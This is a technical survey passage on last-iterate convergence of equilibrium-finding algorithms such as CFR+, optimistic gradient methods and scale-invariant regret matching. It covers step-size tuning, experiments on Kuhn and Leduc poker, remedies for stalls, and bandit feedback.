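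The guarantees apply to these averages. A player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the decision points, so the average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. The current strategies may not converge, as Lee and colleagues proved for CFR in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start by always playing rock, their strategies stay identical and each player's three regrets always sum to zero. The regrets can't all be positive, so at least one action has probability zero in every round, whereas the equilibrium gives each action probability ⅓. In a 3×3 game with a unique equilibrium, Cai and colleagues found that the duality gap of regret matching⁺ was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations, with or without alternating updates.

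In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the last iterate of CFR+ was better than its average. This isn't guaranteed in other games, so comparisons normally use the average of CFR+ and the last iterate of the optimistic methods.

### Three games and four optimistic methods

Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a pursuit game. The Leduc deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player receives a private card and the players bet, then the dealer reveals a public card and they bet again. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. In the pursuit game, an attacker tries to cross a graph in four rounds while the other player moves two patrols to intercept the attacker.

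| Game | Variables per player | Decision points per player | Ceiling 1/(8P) | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 13 and 13 | 6 and 6 | 0.0048 | optimistic methods |
| Leduc poker | 337 and 337 | 144 and 144 | 0.00019 | CFR+ |
| Pursuit game | 52 and 2,029 | 34 and 348 | 0.00006 | optimistic methods |

Lee and colleagues tuned η separately for each optimistic method. On Kuhn poker and the pursuit game, every optimistic method they ran did much better than CFR+. The curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic plot, which indicates linear convergence. The theory does not guarantee linear convergence for the dilated methods on Kuhn poker, which has many equilibria.

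On Leduc poker, CFR+ did best. The optimistic methods were converging too, but without the straight lines seen in the other games.

The comparison is uneven because the plots count iterations instead of computing time. One projection for plain OGDA in the pursuit game takes on the order of 50 million operations, while the number of operations in a CFR+ update is roughly proportional to the size of the game. Plain OGDA might lose its lead in that game if the algorithms were compared by computing time.

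Second, CFR+ used alternating updates and the optimistic methods did not. Lee and colleagues also ran CFR+ with simultaneous updates, and it performed significantly worse. Part of its lead on Leduc may therefore come from alternation. They suggest combining alternation with optimism.

### How much the step size matters on Leduc

Lee and colleagues used step sizes for Leduc poker far above the limit in the convergence proof, because with steps within that limit the methods took too many iterations to show any improvement. They warned that linear convergence might no longer be guaranteed.

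For plain OGDA, a large step need not void it. Suppose the game has its usual stakes, with an ante of one chip, raises of two chips in the first round and four in the second, and at most two raises per round. In the payoff matrix, the row with the largest absolute sum belongs to a player who makes the last possible raise. The opponent can fold and lose 9 chips or call for a pot in which each player has 13, and a quarter of the calls end in a tie. The player's own card and the public card have a joint probability of 2/15, so the row sum is

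(2/15) · (9 + ¾ · 13) = 2.5.

The largest column sum is the same, so L is at most 2.5. Any step size up to 0.05 then satisfies η ≤ 1/(8L), and 0.05 is about 270 times the limit of 1/(8P).

In the rotation model, reducing the error tenfold near a mixed equilibrium takes about 4.6/(ησ)² steps. Since σ can't exceed L, a run with the step size at the ceiling would need at least 460,000 iterations in Kuhn poker and 21 million in Leduc.

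Lee and colleagues later reran dilated OMWU and plain OGDA on Leduc with smaller steps, and both converged quickly over about 100,000 iterations. By the estimate above, plain OGDA needs η to be at least 0.0027, or 15 times the ceiling, to reduce the error tenfold in that time, so the smaller steps were probably still well above the ceiling. Because the rerun used smaller steps and also ran for longer, we can't tell from it whether the original step sizes were too large or the original runs stopped too early.

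Anagnostides and colleagues varied only the step size, running plain OGDA on Kuhn and Leduc poker for 10,000 iterations at each of three values of η. They recorded the duality gaps of the last and average iterates. Both iterates converged, and convergence was substantially faster with larger η. Their theory requires η ≤ 1/(4L). This limit is 0.38 in Kuhn poker, which is about 80 times 1/(8P). In Leduc, with the stakes above, it is at least 0.1, which is more than 500 times 1/(8P).

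### Networks of players

Piliouras and colleagues tested OGDA in a network of five players, each playing Kuhn poker against two others with the same strategy in both games. They searched for the η that gave the fastest convergence and measured the distance to a set of equilibria computed in advance. The strategies converged, but much more slowly than in smaller networks. It's unclear whether the number of players caused the difference, because the smaller networks used random 3×3 games instead of poker.

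Matching pennies, where each player again faces two others, gives a cleaner comparison. Convergence was drastically slower with 20 players than with 4. If the players form a ring, a direct calculation explains much of the slowdown. All the non-zero singular values are equal with 4 players, but with 20 the largest is 3.2 times the smallest. At ησ_max = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes about 7 steps with 4 players and 186 with 20, and no choice of η removes the difference.

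In poker, the size of each game adds to this problem. Piliouras and colleagues limited each player to two games to keep the runs short, and they found Leduc poker hard to simulate with several players.

### Runs from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers often test modified versions of the two methods, and they tune them in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues ran their self-tuning method AdOGD on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, a game of bidding and bluffing about hidden dice. AdOGD performed about as well as PCFR+, a version of CFR+ that forecasts the next loss. However, their plots show the smallest gap reached so far, so the curves can never rise and would hide the overshoot that follows a stall.

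*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* gives tuned step sizes for dilated OMWU with a regularizing term added to the payoffs, the approach of Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues from the previous section. Their proof of a 1/t rate has a gap, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), and the rate holds only for a subset of the iterations.

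The tuning used 20 values of η between 10⁻⁵ and 1, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table lists the chosen value of η for each game, along with the game's size label from the papers. In Goofspiel, the players bid cards for a series of prizes.

| Game | Tuned η |
|---|---|
| Kuhn (3) | 0.0885 |
| Leduc (3) | 0.0263 |
| Leduc (5) | 0.0042 |
| Goofspiel (3) | 0.0023 |
| Goofspiel (4) | 0.0012 |
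| Liar's dice (5) | 0.0001 |
| Liar's dice (6) | 0.0000336 |

The largest tuned step size is more than 2,600 times the smallest, so a step size tuned on one game is of little use in another. The search was also coarse, with neighbouring values differing by a factor of 1.83, so the best η could be almost 1.83 times the chosen one. When steps are small, the chosen η can then need up to 3.4 times as many iterations as the best one.

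The tuned values of η for Kuhn and Leduc are about 18 and 140 times 1/(8P), but the players use a smaller step size, η/α_j, at each decision point j. In this version, the weight α_j is 2 plus twice the largest total weight that follows any one action. In standard Leduc, the weights range from 2 at the last decisions to 150 when the second player responds to an opening check, so η/α_j ranges from 0.013 down to 0.00018.

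Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Learning in Constrained Minimax Games with Negative Momentum*, tested related methods on Kuhn, Leduc, Goofspiel and liar's dice. They write that optimistic methods may not bring a significant speedup in larger games, but they cite Lee and colleagues' Leduc result for this, so their statement isn't independent evidence. On random matrix games, they tuned η to 4 and 7 for OGDA and to 5 and 9 for OMWU. Near a mixed equilibrium, OGDA converges at η = 4 only if the relevant singular values are below 0.144. These step sizes therefore depend on the payoff scale of those games and can't serve as defaults for poker.

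The other recent papers that used OMWU or OGDA as a baseline also tested them on matrix games. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025), methods that adjust the payoffs during the run outperformed OMWU. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, tested OGDA more thoroughly, trying 32 step sizes and then refining the choice with a line search. They compared it with a version of regret matching that needs no tuning. The median speed of regret matching, measured by the slope on a logarithmic plot, was 0.72 times that of tuned OGDA, so it would need about 39% more iterations for the same reduction in error.

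### Why the methods were slow on Leduc

A run can be slow because the theory calls for very small steps, because the game is ill-conditioned (some directions converge much more slowly than others), or because a player is stuck near the boundary. The experiments can separate the first cause from the other two, but they provide much less evidence for distinguishing between those two.

When convergence is slow because the steps are small, a larger η speeds it up, as Anagnostides and colleagues observed on both poker games. This is why nobody in practice limits η to the values for which convergence is proven. But small steps don't explain why CFR+ outperformed the optimistic methods on Leduc, because Lee and colleagues had already tuned η there.

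The size of the game doesn't explain it either. The pursuit game has three times as many variables as Leduc and a ceiling three times lower, yet the optimistic methods did very well on it. Poor conditioning is a more likely cause. In a sequential game, the losses at a decision point are multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions lead there. Suppose a player in Leduc reaches a late decision only if the opponent has taken three actions with probability ⅓ each. That probability is then (2/15) · (1/27), or about 1/200, compared with ⅓ at the player's first decision. Larger pots late in the hand make up for only part of this difference.

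Lee and colleagues used equal weights, so the same η has to work for both decisions. A value small enough for the first may be far too small for the second. CFR+ avoids this problem because the speed of each learner does not depend on the scale of its losses. Consistent with this explanation, Li and Huang found that tuned OGDA was faster than their version of regret matching in a matrix game, where each player has only one decision point.

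This is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments measured the conditioning of Leduc. One could test it by giving late decision points smaller weights α_j, which raises their effective step sizes, and checking whether the gap to CFR+ narrows. The effect of CFR+'s alternating updates would need a separate test in which OGDA and OMWU also alternate.

The evidence on stalls is even weaker. Plain OGDA also did worse than CFR+ on Leduc, although it lacks the long memory that makes OMWU overshoot, so something else must slow it down. Dilated OMWU could suffer from both poor conditioning and stalls, which can't be distinguished in a plot of its duality gap because either can produce a long flat stretch.

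Comparing dilated OGDA with dilated OMWU wouldn't show whether OMWU is stalling either, because small equilibrium probabilities can make OMWU slower near the equilibrium even without a stall. An experiment would have to record the action probabilities at each decision point and check whether rare actions keep losing probability, as they do in a stall, or are already near their final values.

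## What to do when convergence is too slow

If a run is still slow with a well-tuned step size, one can play the average of the strategies, change the game slightly or replace the update rule. The choice depends on the cause, since a stall near the boundary needs a different remedy from badly scaled payoffs or noisy feedback.

### Playing the average

OMWU's average strategies approach equilibrium at a uniform rate even when its last iterate stalls. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a method, A2L, that can be applied to any learning rule and has players play these averages. In round t, the x-player takes four steps, and the y-player does the same with its own gradients.

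1. Get the next strategy x_t from the learning rule, but don't play it.
2. Play the average of all strategies proposed so far, (x_1 + … + x_t)/t, and receive the gradient ḡ_t.
3. Compute g_t = t·ḡ_t − (g_1 + … + g_{t−1}).
4. Pass g_t to the learning rule.

The third step recovers the gradient that the opponent's unplayed strategy y_t would have produced. The opponent also plays an average, and payoffs are linear, so ḡ_t is the mean of Ay_1, …, Ay_t. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent's rule proposes heads with probability 0.5 and then 0.7. The opponent plays the averages, 0.5 and then 0.6, so the x-player's loss from heads is 0 and then 0.2. The third step gives 2 · 0.2 − 0 = 0.4, which is the loss from heads against an opponent who plays heads with probability 0.7.

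The learning rules therefore receive the same gradients as in ordinary self-play, and at each step the players play the average of the ordinary run so far. With OMWU as the learning rule and η = ½, the earlier bound of 4 ln n / T on the duality gap of OMWU's average applies to the last iterate. In the hard game A_δ, this guarantees a gap of 0.001 after about 2,800 steps, however small δ is. Guaranteeing a gap of one in a million would take about 2.8 million steps, so a linearly convergent method is better for high accuracy.

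When one program controls both players, A2L produces the same strategies as a running average and has the same difficulties with neural networks. It is more useful to players who learn during actual play and want their current strategies to be good. A player's regret should never exceed order log T while its opponent cooperates, so a player that sees higher regret can switch to a standard low-regret rule.

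The method requires linear payoffs, and all players must use it from the same round. It also needs accurate gradients, because the third step multiplies any error in ḡ_t by t. In a version for players who see only the payoffs of their sampled actions, they play the t-th average for about t⁴ rounds to estimate its gradient. After t such phases, about t⁵ rounds have passed and the gap is of order 1/t, so the gap after T rounds is of order T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors.

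### Pulling towards a reference strategy

A second remedy penalises each player for moving away from a reference strategy ρ. The payoff becomes

xᵀAy + τ·KL(x, ρ_x) − τ·KL(y, ρ_y),

where τ sets the strength of the pull. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies multiplicative weights to this modified game. The x-player's update is

x_{t+1,i} ∝ (x_{t,i} · ρ_i^(ητ) · e^(−η·g_{t,i}))^(1/(1+ητ)).

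If ρ is uniform, the exponent 1/(1 + ητ) shrinks all log-odds slightly at every step. A gradient from k steps ago therefore has a weight of about e^(−ητk), whereas in OMWU old gradients keep their full weight.

In a direct calculation for A_δ with δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the stall is shorter than under OMWU. The column player recovers in about 1,250 steps instead of 2,500. By then the row player's log-odds are about 13 instead of 68, so the row player switches back much sooner. The probability of column 1 peaks near 0.6, whereas under OMWU it exceeds 0.9.

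The pull also shifts the equilibrium. At the shifted equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating in the modified game. With a uniform reference, the penalty varies by at most τ ln n across the x-player's strategies and τ ln m across the y-player's, so the shifted equilibrium has a duality gap of at most τ(ln n + ln m) in the original game. The next table gives the exact gaps for A_δ with δ = 0.01 and the number of steps needed to reduce the distance to the shifted equilibrium tenfold at η = 0.1.

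| τ | Duality gap at the shifted equilibrium | Steps per tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.00006 | 26,000 |
| 0, with OMWU | 0 | 184,000 |

If τ is below about 0.00013, the pull is too weak to stop plain multiplicative weights from spiraling outward at this step size. Combining the pull with an extragradient step avoids this lower limit on τ. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) proved that such a method reaches a gap of ε in about log(1/ε)/ε steps if τ is proportional to ε.

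One must therefore choose τ for a target accuracy or a fixed number of steps, and the guarantee applies only to the end of the run. This is a weak guarantee, because a player could also get one by running any low-regret rule for T − 1 steps and then playing its average once. Shrinking τ during the run gives a guarantee at every step, but the known rate drops to T^(−1/4). Accelerated versions of OGDA and extragradient instead pull the iterates towards a fixed anchor with a weight that shrinks over time. Their last iterates have a gap of order 1/T, with a constant that grows polynomially with the number of actions.

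Moving the reference removes the bias without weakening the pull. After approximately solving the modified game, the program makes its current strategies the new reference and continues. Near the equilibrium of A_δ with τ = 0.01, each reset reduces the distance to equilibrium to about a fifth of its previous value, provided the program solves each modified game accurately. The perturbed methods of Abe and colleagues (2024 and 2025) use such resets periodically.

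The user now has to choose η, τ and the time between resets. If resets come too early, the strategies are still far from the shifted equilibrium, and if they come too late, steps are wasted. In the matrix-game tests in the previous section, methods that adjust the payoffs during the run outperformed OMWU, so the extra tuning can be worthwhile.

### Regret matching without a step size

Regret matching⁺ has no parameters to tune, but its last iterate stalled in the 3×3 game from the previous section, whose payoff rows are (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1). Cai and colleagues found that predictive regret matching⁺, which adds a forecast of the next regrets before it chooses a strategy, stalled there too. Only the version with both forecasts and alternating updates converged quickly. Standard regret matching⁺ has been proved to converge only in games with a strict equilibrium, where each player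 has a single best response.

The instability comes partly from dividing regrets by their sum to get probabilities. A player with regrets (0.01, 0) always plays the first action, but changing each regret by 0.01, to (0, 0.01), makes it always play the second. Two smoothed versions, extragradient regret matching⁺ and smooth predictive regret matching⁺, prevent such jumps by keeping the sum of the regrets at 1 or more.

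Cai and colleagues proved that the last iterates of both smoothed versions converge, and that their best iterates have a gap of order 1/√T. If the program restarts them whenever the distance between successive iterates has halved, their last iterates converge linearly. But smoothing reintroduces a step size, and convergence is proven only for a narrow range of values. For the smooth predictive version, the upper limit is 1/(8√6·‖A‖·d), where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A and d is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. In the 3×3 game, this limit is about 0.003.

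Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm found a way to stabilise regret matching without a step size. In November 2026, Li and Huang analysed the version that needs one gradient per player per round. Each player stores a vector q of non-negative regrets and its previous payoff vector m, where payoffs are negated losses. Once the first non-zero regrets appear, each round has three steps.

1. Add m to q and subtract a number γ from every entry. Choose γ so that, after setting negative entries to zero, the vector has the same length as q.
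2. Play the actions in proportion to the entries of this vector.
3. Observe the new payoff vector u. Subtract from u − m its expected value under the played strategy, add the result to q + m − γ, and set negative entries to zero. This is the new q.

For example, if q = (0.25, 0) and m = (0.5, 0), their sum is (0.75, 0), so γ = 0.5 restores the original length. As with CFR, rescaling the payoffs leaves the strategies unchanged.

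The length of q acts as the inverse of a step size, because the same payoff vector turns a long vector less than a short one. The length never falls, and forecast errors can increase it, so the effective step size starts large and decreases during the run. Li and Huang proved that the length has a finite limit in every matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium whose unused actions are strictly worse, the strategies follow the same equation as OGDA, with the same upper bound of 1/√3 on α. With alternating updates, the bound is ⅔, and at small step sizes each round makes about twice as much progress.

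No one has proved that the effective step size always settles below the limit, but it did so in all 163 random games with a unique mixed equilibrium. When Li and Huang raised the step size above 1/√3 in simultaneous runs, the strategies moved away from equilibrium in all 860 trials. This lengthened the regret vectors, and in at least 98% of the trials the step size was back below the limit by the end.

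They also ran the method on three matrix games that are hard for older versions of regret matching⁺. The table gives the first round in which the gap fell below 10⁻⁸ or, if the method stalled first, the gap at which it stalled. The two-call version computes a fresh gradient for its forecast, so each round takes two gradient evaluations per player.

| Game | Regret matching⁺ | Predictive regret matching⁺ | Single-call | Two-call |
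|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 3×3 game above | stalls at 0.44 | stalls at 0.34 | 393 | 260 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | stalls at 0.90 | stalls at 0.88 | 99 | 141 |
| 5×5 game with many equilibria | stalls at 0.63 | 551 | 354 | 168 |

Out of 240 random games, the single-call method reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ within 30,000 rounds in 218 with simultaneous updates and 228 with alternating updates. OGDA did so in 216, with a step size tuned separately for each game. The two-call version did so in 236. But finding γ takes time, and with 50 actions, a round of the single-call method takes about six times as long as a projection onto the simplex.

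### The same method in poker

Li and Huang then placed a single-call learner at every decision point, as CFR does. On Kuhn poker, the duality gap fell below 10⁻⁸ after 114 iterations, while the gap for regret matching⁺ stayed near 0.16.

Leduc poker was much harder. The last iterates oscillated during the first 20,000 iterations, and the simultaneous single-call and two-call versions repeatedly swapped rank, so which one did better depended on when the run stopped. The alternating version stopped oscillating sooner. Over the last 2,000 of these iterations, its median gap was 0.00002, compared with 0.012 for simultaneous updates.

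A Leduc run that oscillates for thousands of iterations may still converge. In runs of 100,000 iterations, the oscillations ended and the gap then fell about tenfold every 10,000 iterations. With the alternating version, the gap stayed below 10⁻⁸ from iteration 52,978 and finished at 3 · 10⁻¹³. With the simultaneous version, it had reached 10⁻⁶ and was still falling, while with regret matching⁺ it remained at 0.15.

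Because each learner sets its own step size, the method could avoid the slowdown that differences in payoff scale may have caused for the optimistic methods on Leduc. These poker tests did not include OGDA or OMWU, so they do not show how much the separate step sizes helped. The large difference between the two update schedules suggests that alternation matters at least as much as separate step sizes on Leduc.

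For sequential games, the proven guarantees are weaker than the convergence seen in these runs. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, prove a gap of order 1/T for the average iterate and 1/√T for the best iterate, provided the players keep reaching every part of the game. Whether the last iterate converges at a linear rate is still an open problem.

The regret vectors can also save time when monitoring convergence. In a sequential game, computing the duality gap requires a pass through the tree to find each player's best response. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that, for the two-call version in matrix games, the increase per round in the squared length of the regret vectors is roughly proportional to the squared gap when play is near a unique equilibrium. A similar quantity tracked the gap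 closely in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Using it required 126 times fewer best-response passes in Kuhn and 64 times fewer in Leduc than computing the gap at every iteration.

### A longer look ahead

The long trial step that suits extragradient without constraints would hit the boundary in a matrix game, but a long multiplicative step keeps every probability positive and simply approaches a best response. Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, built a method on this idea. For the x-player, one iteration is

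x̂_i ∝ x_{t,i} · e^(−ξ·(Ay_t)_i), and then x_{t+1,i} ∝ x_{t,i} · e^(−η·(Aŷ)_i),

where ŷ is the y-player's trial strategy. The y-player uses Aᵀx_t, Aᵀx̂ and plus signs. The trial step size ξ is large and the real step size η is small.

In A_δ, this prevents the stall. Suppose ξ is so large that both trial strategies are exact best responses. The row player's trial strategy is then row 1 when the probability of column 1 is below its equilibrium value, and row 2 when it is above. The column player reacts to these trial strategies, so the probability of column 1 stays near 0.495 instead of falling to 0.08. The row player's log-odds rise by η/2 per step and reach their equilibrium value of 4.6 after about 92 steps at η = 0.1.

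The parameter ξ has to be finite for the pair to settle, because with exact best responses it would keep jumping around the equilibrium at a distance of order η. In the linear approximation, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηξs²) steps, where s is the relevant singular value for OMWU. For A_δ with δ = 0.01, s is 0.05, so at η = 0.1 and ξ = 9 the reduction takes about 1,000 steps, compared with 184,000 for OMWU at the same η.

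Fasoulakis and colleagues proved that their method converges in games with a unique equilibrium if η is small enough, ξ is large enough and ηξ < 1. In their experiments, it needed fewer steps than OMWU, by an average factor of about 10 in small games and up to several hundred in larger ones. Each step requires two gradient evaluations per player, so the saving in computation is smaller.

In August 2026, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, added a rate. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and η ≤ ½, the KL divergence falls by at least

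η · (duality gap − 4η)

per step when the trial strategies are exact best responses. Unlike OMWU, the method keeps making progress near the boundary as long as the gap is well above 4η. The duality gap therefore falls geometrically until the pair is an approximate equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough, it continues to fall geometrically towards zero. The constants depend on the game, as they do for OMWU.

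In their tests, the method matched OGDA and sometimes outperformed it. But it does not have low regret, so it is better suited to computing an equilibrium than to playing against an opponent who may be hostile. It also has two step sizes to tune. If an action's probability is tiny, a moderate ξ cannot make that action likely in the trial strategy, even when it is the best response.

### When players see only payoffs

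All the methods so far use the expected payoff of every action. In many repeated games, a player sees only a noisy payoff for the action it chose. This is called bandit feedback, and it makes last-iterate convergence slower than average-iterate convergence.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Harder Path* with pairs of 2×2 games that differ by an amount proportional to ε. In both games, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to play each column with probability 1/2, which makes the two rows equally good. Once the column player reaches it, the row player can no longer tell from its payoffs which game it is playing. If the column player is at a distance d from equilibrium, each round gives information of order (dε)². Convergence requires d to shrink to about ε, so T rounds give information of order Tε⁴. The row player can tell the games apart only if this is at least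 a constant, so ε can't be smaller than about T^(−1/4).

This is the best possible rate for a guarantee that holds with high probability. If only the expected gap has to be small, the players can play far from equilibrium in a fraction ε of the rounds. They then gather information of order Tε³, which improves the best possible rate to T^(−1/3). The average iterates can reach T^(−1/2).

In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues attain a convergence rate of T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability in matrix and sequential games. Their regularizer, the log barrier, grows steeply near the boundary of the strategy set, which keeps the players exploring every action. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026)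 extends the rate to general convex strategy sets.

Recording the opponent's actions removes this obstacle, because each payoff then gives information about a known matrix entry. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, used these records to obtain a gap of order d²/√T after T rounds, with d actions per player. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced this to √(d/T), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.01 in a small game takes about 10⁸ rounds at the rate T^(−1/4) and 10⁴ at T^(−1/2). In self-play and in comparisons of two language model responses, both actions are already known, so it makes sense to use them.

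These rates are a poor guide to short runs. Zhang's algorithm works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. With the parameters from the proof, two actions per player and 95% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 4.8 million rounds and guarantees only a gap of 1, where the maximum is 2. Hait and colleagues did test their method on a benchmark of security games, where it converged faster than both earlier methods that ignore the opponent's actions and simple baselines that use them.

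*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* lists a rate of T^(−1/7) for a 2025 perturbed gradient method in which players instead receive the whole gradient with random noise. This improves on the previous year's rate of T^(−1/10).

### When the game changes periodically

Optimism relies on the last gradient being a good prediction of the next one. When the payoffs change from round to round, the prediction can be poor even if the equilibrium stays the same. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, give an example with two actions per player. The payoff matrix has zeros on the diagonal, and its other two entries are 1 in odd rounds and −1 in even rounds. In every round, the equilibrium is for both players to play each action with probability 1/2.

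In this game, OMWU with a small step size provably moves away from the equilibrium unless it starts there, and the KL divergence tends to infinity. Consecutive gradients have opposite signs, so the forecast 2g_t − g_{t−1} is close to 3g_t, and the correction that normally damps the rotation reinforces it. A direct calculation shows that, near the equilibrium, the distance to it grows about three times as fast as under plain multiplicative weights.

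Extragradient multiplicative weights computes its second gradient with the current matrix, so the change of sign does no harm. Feng and colleagues proved that it converges in every periodic game whose matrices share a unique equilibrium that uses every action, if η times the largest matrix norm is below 1. The players must be able to evaluate the same matrix twice before it changes.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

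| Symptom | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The gap falls smoothly, and doubling η makes it fall about four times as fast | Keep the method and raise η | Monitoring the gap |
| OMWU stalls with one player almost pure and its rarest action becoming rarer | OGDA, a pull towards a reference, or a look-ahead best response | A projection, a choice of τ, or a second gradient and step size |
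| OMWU stalls, but a moderate accuracy is enough | Average the strategies, or use A2L if the players must play the average | Storing averages; exact gradients for A2L |
| A regularised run settles at a positive gap | Reduce τ or move the reference to the current strategies | More steps, or a reset schedule |
| Payoffs differ greatly in scale between decision points | Single-call scale-invariant regret matching, with alternating updates | More time per round; no linear rate proved for sequential games |
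| Regret matching⁺ or its predictive version keeps cycling | The scale-invariant version, or a smoothed version with restarts | A search for γ, or a step size |
| The last iterate oscillates for thousands of iterations on a poker game | Alternate the updates and run longer before judging | Up to 100,000 iterations on Leduc |
| Players see only their own payoffs | Record the opponent's actions; if that is impossible, use a log-barrier method | Many rounds, especially without the opponent's actions |
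| Payoffs change periodically around a fixed equilibrium | Extragradient multiplicative weights | Two gradients from the same round's matrix |
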